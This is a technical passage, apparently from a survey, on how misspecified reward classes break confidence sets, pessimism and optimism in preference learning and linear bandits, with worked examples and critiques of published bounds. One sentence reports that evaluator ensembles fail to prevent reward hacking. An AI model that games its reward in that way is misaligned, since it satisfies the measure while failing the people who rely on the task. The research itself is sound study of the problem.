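The subtracted term is the mean reward under a known reference distribution, such as the distribution of one of the two responses in each recorded pair. It is subtracted because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. If $r^*$ is in the set, the minimum is a lower bound on the policy's true advantage over the reference.

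With high probability, the regret relative to any target policy is then at most of order

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is now the bracketing number and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed reward gaps. The factor $C_r$ is the largest ratio, over all rewards in the class, between the error in the target policy's advantage and the root-mean-square gap error on the recorded pairs. It depends only on how well the data cover the target policy, and not on how well they cover every policy the method might choose. If the target is the reference itself, $C_r$ is zero, so the chosen policy should never be worse than the reference.

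Restricting the class can lower both $N$ and $C_r$, which makes the bound look better on two counts while making realizability less plausible.

Online methods collect new comparisons, and many are optimistic. The simplest version picks the policy with the highest value under any reward in the set. If $r^*$ is in the set, that value is at least as high as the best achievable one. The chosen policy can then be poor only where the set is still wide, and running it produces data that narrow the set. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues keep the policies that could still be nearly optimal and run the pair about which the remaining preference functions disagree most. *OPRIDE* (2026) shortlists policies by their pessimistic values, then collects comparisons between the two on which the rewards in the set disagree most.

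### Where the proof uses realizability

The inequality that justifies the radius holds whether or not $r^*$ belongs to the class. Applied to $\hat r$, it gives $L(r^*)\ge L(\hat r)-\gamma$, so the true reward fits the data well enough to be in the confidence set. But the set contains only members of the class, so Zhan and colleagues' proof that it contains $r^*$ needs the assumption that $r^*\in\mathcal F$.

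Everything after that relies on this step. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the advantage of policy $\pi$ over the reference under reward $r$, and $\pi_t$ for the target policy. Then

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_t)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V_{r^*}(\pi_t)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_r(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V_{r^*}(\pi_t)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_r(\pi_t).$$

The left inequality replaces the true advantage of $\hat\pi$ with the pessimistic one, which is valid only if $r^*$ is in the set. The right inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic advantage of any policy. The remaining term is the error of one reward function in the set on the target policy, which $C_r$ converts into an error on the recorded pairs.

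To show that the error on the recorded pairs is small, the proof uses realizability again, this time without saying so. A lemma bounds the mean squared error in a reward's predicted probabilities by a multiple of

$$\frac{L(r^*)-L(r)+\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $r^*$ is in the class, its likelihood can't exceed that of $\hat r$, so $L(r^*)-L(r)$ is at most $\gamma$ for every $r$ in the set, and the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. If $r^*$ is outside the class, $L(r^*)-L(\hat r)$ can grow in proportion to $n$, and the bound levels off.

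### A narrow set around the wrong reward

In the worked-examples problem, answers with 0, 1 and 2 examples have true rewards 0, 2 and 1, and the model scores each answer as $\theta$ times its number of examples. Suppose the class contains 100 values of $\theta$, from −2.45 to 2.5 in steps of 0.05, and annotators compare only the answers with one and two examples. The best fit is $\theta=-1$.

The uniformly closest member, $\theta=0.5$, predicts that 62% of annotators prefer two examples to one, but only 27% do. Its average log-likelihood per comparison is 0.26 below that of the best fit, so with a radius of 7.6, the set should exclude it after about 30 comparisons. The candidate $\theta=0$ is 0.11 below the best fit per comparison and is excluded after about 70. From then on, every reward in the set scores the worst answer, the one with no examples, highest.

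The pessimistic lower bound is then false. The recorded responses contain one or two examples equally often, so their mean true reward is 1.5. After 1,000 comparisons, the confidence set runs from about −1.25 to −0.75, which gives the answer with no examples an advantage of at least 1.1 over the recorded responses. That answer is actually worse by 1.5. More comparisons raise the lower bound on its advantage towards 1.5, so the wrong choice appears more certain.

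A richer class gives the opposite result on the same data. Suppose the score also includes a weight on the squared number of examples, again with 100 possible values, and the 10,000 combinations include the true weights of 3.5 and −1.5. The radius rises only to 12.2, but the set is much wider. After 1,000 comparisons, every reward in the set scores one example above two, but their scores for the answer with no examples vary widely, because it was never compared with anything. A pessimistic policy therefore avoids that answer and chooses the one with one example, which is the best. With the smaller class, the apparent certainty about the answer with no examples came entirely from assuming that scores follow a straight line.

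Optimism also fails in the smaller class. If an online method starts from those 1,000 comparisons and considers only policies that are optimal for some reward in the confidence set, it always produces answers with no examples. Comparing two such answers gives no information about $\theta$, so the set never changes. The method loses 2 in every round, or 20,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Exact optimisation over a likelihood set is hard for neural networks. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard limit with a penalty for low likelihood. A more common approach is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes rules that take the minimum of their scores, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the example, if ten models were each trained on their own 1,000 comparisons between answers with one example and answers with two, their weights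 would mostly fall between −1.15 and −0.85. The minimum of their scores would still favour the answer with no examples.

Real ensembles have a similar weakness. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), even ensembles with separately pretrained members don't eliminate reward hacking, because all members share some failures. The paper also cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model. Shared pretraining differs from a restricted reward class, but in both cases agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

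### How much wider the set must be

No radius can put $r^*$ into a set made of other functions. A wide enough radius can, however, keep the member $\bar f$ that is uniformly closest to $r^*$. If $\bar f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$, ignoring constants added per prompt, it misjudges any reward gap by at most $2\varepsilon$. The KL divergence between choices with reward gaps $u$ and $v$ is at most $(u-v)^2/8$, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The expected loss of $\bar f$ relative to $r^*$ is therefore at most

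$$\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{8}=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

per comparison. In the example $\varepsilon=0.75$, so the limit is 0.28, and $\theta=0.5$ actually loses 0.26.

The actual loss fluctuates around its expected value. For a given pair, the difference in log-likelihood between $r^*$ and $\bar f$ takes one of two values, depending on the annotator's choice, and these are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the total fluctuation over $n$ comparisons to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\log(1/\delta)}$, except with probability $\delta$. Combining this with the earlier inequality for $\hat r$ gives the radius

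$$\gamma=\log\frac N\delta+\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\log\frac1\delta},$$

which keeps $\bar f$ in the set with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The table compares the two radii for 100 candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The last two columns convert each radius into the typical amount by which the reward gaps of the set's members can differ from those of the best fit, for pairs with nearly even odds.

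| Comparisons | Usual radius | Inflated radius | Gap difference, usual | Gap difference, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 20.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 585 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The inflated set stops shrinking at a gap difference of 0.20, or $2\varepsilon$. Any fixed slack per comparison eventually stops the set from shrinking, because a reward whose average loss falls within the slack stays in the set no matter how many comparisons are added.

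A lower bound from the inflated set holds for $\bar f$, so it needs a further correction of $2\varepsilon$ to hold for $r^*$. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the radius becomes about 347, and the set contains every candidate from −2.45 to 0.70. Inflation removes the false certainty here, but it also leaves no reason to change the policy, because no policy now has a positive pessimistic advantage over the recorded responses. The best pessimistic advantage is zero, and every policy that averages 1.5 examples attains it. One such policy copies the recorded responses and has a mean true reward of 1.5. Another produces two examples three quarters of the time and none otherwise, and its mean true reward is only 0.75.

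The formula needs $\varepsilon$ or an upper bound on it. If the value is too small, $\bar f$ can eventually fall out of the set because its loss can accumulate faster than the radius grows, but a value that is too large leaves the set permanently wider than necessary. The comparisons may not reveal $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\theta=-1$ predicts every recorded choice as well as $r^*$ does, so even unlimited data would be consistent with $\varepsilon=0$.

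Analyses of reinforcement learning with numerical rewards enlarge the radius in a similar way. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (2023) adds to the squared radius a term proportional to the approximation error times the amount of data. For small errors, this term is more conservative than one proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

Faulty labels need a different correction. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) adds a term for the total amount of corruption, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) adds one for how far the sources' preferences depart from the true ones. If the total error in the labels is fixed, its effect fades as good data accumulate, but a restricted reward class can cause errors on every comparison, in which case the total keeps growing.

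### Inflating intervals for linear rewards

In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) inflate a confidence interval for each option's reward instead of a likelihood radius. Their learner chooses which options to measure, observes noisy numerical rewards, and tries to find every option within a given tolerance of the best. The title uses ε for that tolerance, but here $\varepsilon$ still stands for approximation error. Each option's mean reward is a linear score in $d$ features plus a deviation of at most $\varepsilon$.

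In round $r$, they widen the interval's half-width from $\varepsilon_r$, which covers sampling error, to

$$\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from least squares. Let $V$ be the sum of $aa^\top$ over the feature vectors $a$ of the $t$ measured options. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the deviations can shift the predicted score of an option with features $a$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{t\,a^\top V^{-1}a}$. The learner spreads its measurements so that $a^\top V^{-1}a$ is at most about $d/t$ for every option, so the shift is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This bounds the error in the option's linear score, and the option's true mean can differ from that score by a further $\varepsilon$. In the example about worked examples, nobody chose the comparisons to limit the largest prediction error, so no such bound applies.

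With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the extra width is 0.1. If the learner keeps the original intervals, Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees a correct answer only when every option is more than $2\varepsilon\sqrt d=0.2$ from the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. If the closest option is 0.25 away, subtracting 0.2 leaves only 0.05, so the main term in the number of measurements is 25 times what it would be without misspecification.

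They also state that, with the inflated intervals, the algorithm needs no more rounds than it would if rewards were exactly linear. This can't be true for options close to the cut-off. The half-width never falls below 0.1 in this example, so the learner could never tell whether an option 0.05 from the cut-off is above or below it.

Another version of their method centres the confidence region on the projection of the true mean rewards onto the linear class, weighted by how often the learner has measured each option. The usual radius is then valid, whereas earlier methods added a term of order $\varepsilon^2t$ to it, similar to the $n\varepsilon^2/2$ above. The learner still has to infer the true rewards from the projection. The theorem for this version requires every option to be more than $2\varepsilon(\sqrt d+2)$ from the cut-off. This is 0.24 in the example, slightly stricter than before.

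Both versions require a known bound on $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues argue that a model known to be wrong by an unknown amount is no more useful than having no model. They show that once the allowed deviation passes a certain size, at most the difference between the best and worst mean rewards, the linear structure no longer reduces the number of measurements any method needs. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) also requires a known error level for linear bandits whose options change with context, although some methods for a fixed set of options adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$.

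### Covering the best fit instead

Statisticians also respond to misspecification with confidence sets that aim to cover the best-fit reward instead of the true one. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) starts from universal inference, which fits a pilot estimate to half of the data and keeps every candidate that makes the other half at least $\delta$ times as probable as the pilot does. If the class contains the truth, the set covers it with probability at least $1-\delta$ at any sample size.

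When the class omits the true reward, such sets can exclude even the best fit within the class. Park and colleagues show this with a nearly fair coin, and the same happens with comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ slightly more than 50% of the time, and the class has two rewards, one predicting 75% and the other 25%. The reward that predicts 75% fits best, but only by a small margin. Each comparison changes the difference in log-likelihood between the two by $\log3$, or about 1.1, in an almost random direction. After 1,000 comparisons the difference is typically around 35 in either direction, while the radius for two candidates is only $\log(2/0.05)$, or 3.7. The ordinary likelihood set therefore excludes the best fit about 46% of the time. Universal inference with 1,000 comparisons in each half excludes it about 23% of the time, because exclusion also requires the pilot estimate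 to be the wrong reward.

Their remedy is to estimate how much the difference fluctuates and set the radius accordingly. The robust set keeps a candidate if its log-likelihood on the second half is below the pilot's by no more than

$$z\,\hat s\,\sqrt{n_0},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of comparisons in that half, $\hat s$ is the standard deviation of the difference per comparison, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. In the example this comes to about 57. Coverage of the best fit approaches at least 95% as data accumulate, provided that the differences in log-likelihood don't have extreme tails. For bounded rewards this always holds, and another version with a known bound is valid at any sample size. Averaged over comparisons, the slack falls as $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, so the set still closes in on the best fit under suitable limits on the size of the class.

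The ordinary sets don't always fail. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) finds that, under misspecification, universal inference can cover the best fit too rarely, exactly as often as intended, or almost always. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) constructs sets for the minimiser of an expected loss, and these sets remain valid even if a learner checks them after every comparison. According to a follow-up, *Multiple Testing in Generalized Universal Inference* (2024), their validity depends on a condition on the loss that the log loss satisfies when the model is correct.

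| Method | Slack allowed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood set | Fixed total | $r^*$, if the class contains it |
| Inflated likelihood set | Total grows with $n\varepsilon^2$ | The member uniformly closest to $r^*$, if $\varepsilon$ is known |
| Li and colleagues' inflated intervals | $\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per option | Each option's linear score, if $\varepsilon$ is known |
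| Park and colleagues' robust set | Total grows with $\sqrt n$ | The best-fit reward |

A confidence set that covers the best fit helps identify which member of the class describes the data best, but it doesn't make a policy safe. When annotators compare only one example with two, the robust set shrinks toward $\theta=-1$, and a pessimistic policy based on it again picks the answer with no examples. Park and colleagues also construct sets for other measures of fit, such as total variation distance, which are less sensitive to rare events than KL divergence. Those sets wouldn't help here, because $\theta=-1$ predicts the compared pairs perfectly, so it is the best fit by any of these measures.

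## Linear bandits whose rewards are only nearly linear

Li and colleagues' learner only has to identify good options at the end, so measuring a bad one only takes time. In a bandit problem, the learner is judged on every choice it makes. It picks one of $k$ actions in each of $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward for that action only. Its regret is the difference between the best action's mean reward and the mean reward of the action it picked, summed over all rounds. In a linear bandit, each action has $d$ known features, and its mean reward is a linear function of them. In a contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round. For example, each round may bring a new prompt with its own set of possible responses.

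Most of the theory of misspecified bandits assumes numerical rewards instead of comparisons. It shows precisely how much a learner that collects its own data loses when its reward class is only nearly correct. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all actions, between the mean reward and the score from the closest linear function. It includes any constant offset between the two, because numerical rewards reveal that offset.

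### One action that doesn't fit

When rewards are exactly linear, good algorithms have regret of order $d\sqrt T$, however many actions there are. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm that achieves this regret on linear problems has regret proportional to $T$ on some problem where only one action's reward departs from the linear model.

The argument is easiest to follow with many actions. Suppose an algorithm's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 10,000 on every linear problem. In one such problem, one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and 100,000 others have a mean reward of 0. Each bad choice adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm makes at most 20,000 bad choices on average, or 0.2 per bad action. At least one bad action therefore has at least an 80% chance of never being tried. Now suppose that action's mean reward is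 raised to 1. Until the algorithm tries it, its observations are the same as before, so the chance that it never does is still at least 80%. Every round without that action now adds at least 0.5 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least 400,000.

The algorithm does well on linear problems because the features let it skip most actions, and that is why it misses the exception.

A large misfit can also be harmful with only two actions. Suppose the first action has feature 1 and mean reward −1, and the second has feature 2 and mean reward −0.5. However often the learner tries each action, the fitted weight is between −1 and −0.25, apart from noise, and any negative weight makes the first action look better. An optimistic algorithm eventually settles on the first action and loses 0.5 per round. Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm, can fail this way.

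The proposed remedy is to test for linearity before choosing an algorithm. A linear score can fit any $d$ actions with independent features exactly, so the test samples $d+1$ actions. If their rewards look linear, the learner runs OFUL. Otherwise it runs UCB, an optimistic algorithm that ignores features and has regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$. The test works if most groups of $d+1$ actions violate linearity, but it can't reliably detect a single action that breaks the linear pattern. With 10 features and 10,000 actions, the 11 sampled actions include that one only 0.11% of the time.

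### Eliminating actions in phases

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study what happens when any action can depart from linearity, but only by a small $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. It selects a small set of the remaining actions, and decides how often to try each, so that least squares can predict the reward of every remaining action reasonably well. A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that such a selection exists, and roughly $4d\log\log d$ actions are enough.
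2. It tries those actions and fits a linear score to the rewards.
3. It eliminates every action whose predicted reward is too far below the highest prediction.
4. It doubles the number of trials and starts again with the actions that are left.

If mean rewards span a range of at most 1, the expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{dT\log(kT)}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\log T.$$

The first term is the regret from noise, and the second is the regret from misspecification, about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from least squares, as in Li and colleagues' intervals. The factor $\log T$ appears because each phase can eliminate the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. If $\varepsilon$ is known, the learner can remove the $\log T$ factor by widening the elimination threshold enough to keep the best action.

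Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise and misspecification terms are equal at $T=1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the number of features. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the misspecification term is larger after 10,000 rounds. For the same $\varepsilon$, with 100 features and a million rounds, the noise term is 10,000 and the misspecification term is 100,000.

Ordinary prediction avoids the factor $\sqrt d$. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the $n$ training inputs, the mean-square error of least squares is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. A bandit learner seeks out the actions with the highest predictions, including those that are high by mistake, so its inputs aren't average ones.

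### A best action hidden among nearly orthogonal features

No algorithm can avoid the factor $\sqrt d$ in general, apart from logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues prove this using the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles. For any $k$ that isn't too large, there are $k$ feature vectors of length 1 whose inner products are all between $-c$ and $c$, where

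$$c=\sqrt{\frac{8\log k}{d-1}}.$$

Suppose the best action has a reward of $\varepsilon/c$ and every other action has a reward of 0. The linear score whose weight vector is $\varepsilon/c$ times the best action's features predicts that action's reward exactly and gives every other action a value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the rewards are within $\varepsilon$ of linear. But because every wrong action has the same reward, trying one doesn't show which of the remaining actions is best, and the learner has to try them one by one.

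If $d-1=4{,}096$ (about the size of the hidden state in the earlier examples) and there are 10,000 actions, $c$ is 0.134 and the hidden action is about $7.5\varepsilon$ better than the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its reward is 0.75, and finding it takes about 5,000 tries on average.

Lattimore and colleagues state that the expected regret is at least $\varepsilon/c$ times the smaller of $T$ and $(k-1)/2$. The bound has the correct order, but it slightly overstates the number of wasted rounds when $T$ is near $k/2$. With 10,000 actions and 5,000 rounds, a learner that recognises the best action as soon as it tries it wastes 3,750 rounds on average, whereas the bound implies about 5,000.

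Under a related bound, any learner needs at least $\frac12\exp\big(\frac{d-1}{8}(\varepsilon/\delta)^2\big)$ tries to find an action within $\delta$ of the best, even without noise, if there are enough actions. For $d-1=4{,}096$, this is $\frac12\exp\big(512(\varepsilon/\delta)^2\big)$.

| Required accuracy $\delta$ | Tries needed, at least |
|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon$ | $2\times10^{55}$ |
| $5\varepsilon$ | 390 million |
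| $7.5\varepsilon$ | 4,500 |
| $10\varepsilon$ | 84 |

In the other direction, Lattimore and colleagues guarantee an error of at most about $183\varepsilon$ after about 34,700 tries without noise. With 10,000 actions, trying every action once would be quicker. The guarantee becomes useful when there are far more actions and $\varepsilon$ is very small. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, for example, the guaranteed error is at most about 0.18.

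These are worst cases over all possible features, and a real set of features may be much easier. For a given set, suppose the learner tries the best choice of $q$ actions, and let $\lambda$ be the largest factor by which a linear score's size on any action can exceed its largest size on those $q$. Without noise, $q$ tries are enough to estimate every reward to within slightly more than $\varepsilon(1+2\lambda)$, but not always to within $\varepsilon(1+\lambda)$. If every action's features are an average of the tried actions' features, $\lambda$ is 1 and the dimension has no effect.

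### When a learner can avoid the factor

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) sorts earlier work on misspecified bandits by how regret grows, and most of the regret bounds it lists grow in proportion to $T$. But a large gap between the best and second-best actions can stop regret from growing. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines the gap $\Delta$ as the smallest loss in expected reward from any suboptimal choice. If the misspecification level $\varepsilon$ is below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the paper's algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ with high probability, however long it runs.

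The algorithm fits its linear score only to rounds in which the chosen action's reward was still uncertain. There can be only about $d^2/\Delta^2$ such rounds, which limits how much the deviations from linearity can accumulate. In all other rounds, the chosen action's reward is less than $\Delta$ below the best, so the action must be optimal, because every suboptimal action is at least $\Delta$ worse. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same result without knowing $\Delta$. They also adapt the hidden-action example to show that efficient learning is impossible once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

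The constants in the theorem are large. With 100 features and a gap of 0.5, $\Delta/\sqrt d$ is 0.05, but the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.00008 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the features and weights have length at most 1. A large gap is also unlikely for open-ended text, because a small change of wording can produce a response that is only slightly worse.

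Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, remove the factor of $\sqrt d$ from the error by assuming that only $s$ of the $d$ weights are non-zero. Their method starts with a candidate for every choice of $s$ features and every combination of weights on a fine grid. Like Amortila and colleagues' disagreement-based regression, it looks for inputs on which the candidates' predictions differ. When two predictions for an action differ by more than about $2.5\varepsilon$, it tries that action and discards at least one of the candidates. The surviving candidates predict every reward to within order $\varepsilon$.

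The number of tries is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^s$ times the number of ways to choose $s$ features from $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 4,096 features, that is about 840 million tries, ignoring constants, if two features matter and about $4\times10^{39}$ if ten do. If an error of order $s\varepsilon$ is acceptable, Dong and Yang need only a number of tries polynomial in $s/\varepsilon$. This error is smaller than $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ when $s$ is well below $\sqrt d$. With ten relevant features out of 4,096, for example, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by 10 rather than 64. For target errors between $\varepsilon$ and $s\varepsilon$, such as $\varepsilon\sqrt s$, they prove that an exponential dependence on $s$ is unavoidable.

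With few actions, the learner can ignore the features. UCB's regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, and it is below $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ when $k<\varepsilon^2dT$. With 100 features, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a million rounds, this holds for fewer than 10,000 actions. This is consistent with the lower bound, because a learner that can try every action eventually finds the hidden one.

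In a contextual problem, the learner may never see the same action twice, so it can't ignore the features. But *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) builds on a result that the regret per round from misspecification can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ if each round offers only $K$ actions. For a system that chooses among four candidate responses to each prompt, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ would then be 2 instead of 64.

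### Adapting to an unknown error

Eliminating actions in phases is also unsuitable for contextual problems, and the usual optimistic algorithm, LinUCB, can fail badly if its uncertainty bonus does not account for $\varepsilon$. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. During the first half of the rounds, the learner must alternate between an action with features $(\varepsilon,0)$ and one with features $(0,\varepsilon)$, whose rewards deviate from the linear score by $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ respectively. The rewards are therefore $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, so the learner estimates the weights as −0.5 and 0.5, the reverse of the truth.

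In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features $(2,1)$ and reward 0.5, and one with features $(0,0)$ and reward 0. It predicts a reward of −0.5 for the better action. If the first half was long enough to make the confidence interval narrow, the learner picks the zero-reward action in every remaining round. Because that action's features are both zero, choosing it provides no information that could correct the mistake. The learner loses 0.5 per round, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

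A corrected version of LinUCB adds a bonus equal to the largest prediction error that deviations of size $\varepsilon$ could have caused. In the example this bonus is about 3, so the learner tries the better action and corrects its mistake. But the correction requires knowing $\varepsilon$, and Lattimore and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could work without that knowledge.

A learner can't simply estimate $\varepsilon$ from its data, because $\varepsilon$ depends on actions it may never have tried. In the hidden-action example, every observed reward is 0 until the learner finds the best action. A linear score with all weights zero fits those observations perfectly, which suggests $\varepsilon=0$.

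Foster and colleagues solve this by running several learners with different guesses about $\varepsilon$. Each learner predicts the available actions' rewards and then picks one action at random, favouring those with high predictions. A learner with a larger guess explores more. The guesses are $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and so on, with about $\log T$ learners for $T$ rounds. A million rounds require 13 learners, with guesses from 0.37 down to 0.000002. Unless $\varepsilon$ is negligible, one of the guesses is within a factor of $e$ of it.

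A wrong guess $\varepsilon'$ multiplies the main misspecification term in a learner's regret bound by

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}.$$

This factor is 2 when the guess is correct, 3.1 when it is off by a factor of $e$, and 10.1 when it is off by a factor of 10, so the grid doesn't need to be fine.

A master algorithm chooses which learner to follow in each round based on the rewards each has earned, which are observable, unlike $\varepsilon$. A learner that the master rarely follows gets little data, so its rewards may never show how well it can perform. To compensate, Foster and colleagues weight each observation by one divided by the probability of following that learner. If the largest such weight is $\rho$, the noise term in the learner's bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt\rho$. They design the master so that its own regret bound contains a negative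 term that cancels the enlarged noise term. Because $\rho$ does not affect the misspecification term, they can tune the master without knowing $\varepsilon$.

For linear rewards, the combined regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt T\log T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T.$$

This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of contexts in advance. Its $\varepsilon$ can also be the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest deviation among the available actions in each round. If that deviation is 0.5 for 1% of prompts and zero for the others, the root mean square is 0.05, although the uniform error is 0.5. The bound compares the learner with the best available action in every round, whereas an agnostic guarantee compares the learner only with the best policy in a given class.

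Two papers from 2026 use the same ideas in other settings. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends guarantees for misspecified rewards to contexts that follow a Markov chain instead of arriving independently. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* treats a reward that drifts over time as a fixed linear reward with some misspecification, and its bounds have the same form as those of Foster and colleagues.

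### How a KL penalty changes the cost

Hong and colleagues compare the learner with the KL-penalised optimum for the true reward instead of with the best action. They define regret as the loss in net value, which is mean reward minus the KL penalty. In each round, their learner fits a reward by least squares to the numerical rewards observed so far. It then adds an uncertainty bonus and $\varepsilon$, clips the result to between 0 and 1, and samples an action from the KL-penalised optimum for this optimistic reward.

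For a finite class of $N$ rewards, they state that regret is at most of order

$$\frac1\beta\Big[d_E\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\varepsilon^2\Big]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidate rewards that nearly agree on all earlier actions can still disagree about the next. For linear rewards it is about $d$, up to logarithms. Misspecification then adds $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ per round. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=1$ that is 0.0001, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt d=0.1$ for 100 features. The square appears for the same reason as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound.

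This is consistent with the lower bound because, with a strong KL penalty, the benchmark also rarely chooses the hidden action. The table uses the earlier example with 10,000 actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a hidden reward of 0.75. The reference policy chooses all actions equally often, and a learner that hasn't found the hidden action can do no better on average than copy that policy.

| $\beta$ | Benchmark's probability of the hidden action | Loss per round before finding it | $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ |
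|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.00004 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The conflict is real when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.05$ the benchmark nearly always picks the hidden action, and the loss per round exceeds $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. A constant in the bound could absorb the difference here, but in general the ratio of the loss per round to $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ can reach $(d-1)/(32(\log k)^2)$. This ratio grows without limit as $d$ increases, even with only $d^3$ actions, and the search then lasts too long for the $d_E$ term to cover the loss. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated for every $\beta$.

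The problem appears to be that the uncertainty bonus has a multiplier that depends only on $\log(NT/\delta)$. The squared distance between the fitted reward and the closest class member, summed over past rounds, can grow in proportion to $T\varepsilon^2$, and the multiplier has to grow with it, for the same reason that the likelihood set in the previous section needed a larger radius. With that change, the rest of the argument gives an added regret of about $d\varepsilon^2/\beta$ per round for linear rewards, up to logarithms. This is the square of Lattimore and colleagues' $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, divided by $\beta$, so it is smaller than theirs when $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is smaller than $\beta$. With 100 features, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, this term is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

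Hong and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is known, but suggest running learners with a grid of guesses if it isn't. They also caution that a KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, and leave preference feedback to future work.

### Learning from comparisons with faulty labels

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions per round and sees only which one wins. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume an exactly linear reward but let an adversary flip up to $C$ labels after seeing the chosen pair and the true preference. Their learner maximises a weighted likelihood. It gives less weight to comparisons about which it was still very uncertain, because a flipped label does the most damage there. If the learner knows $C$, its regret is at most of order

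$$\kappa d\,(\sqrt T+C),$$

where $\kappa$ is again one divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* allows small errors in every label. In each of $T$ episodes, $M$ sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$. Regret is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference. If the ideal reward is linear and the dynamics are known, regret is at most of order $d(\sqrt{T/M}+\omega)$, and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of $\sqrt{T/M}$ and $\omega$, up to logarithmic factors.

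More sources reduce noise but don't remove a bias they share. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, $\sqrt{T/M}$ is 50, so extra sources stop helping much once $\omega$ is above 50. Treating the labels as unbiased can lead to much higher regret, of order $\omega\sqrt T$. For $\omega=20$ that is 2,000, while the paper's method limits the regret due to bias to order $20d$.

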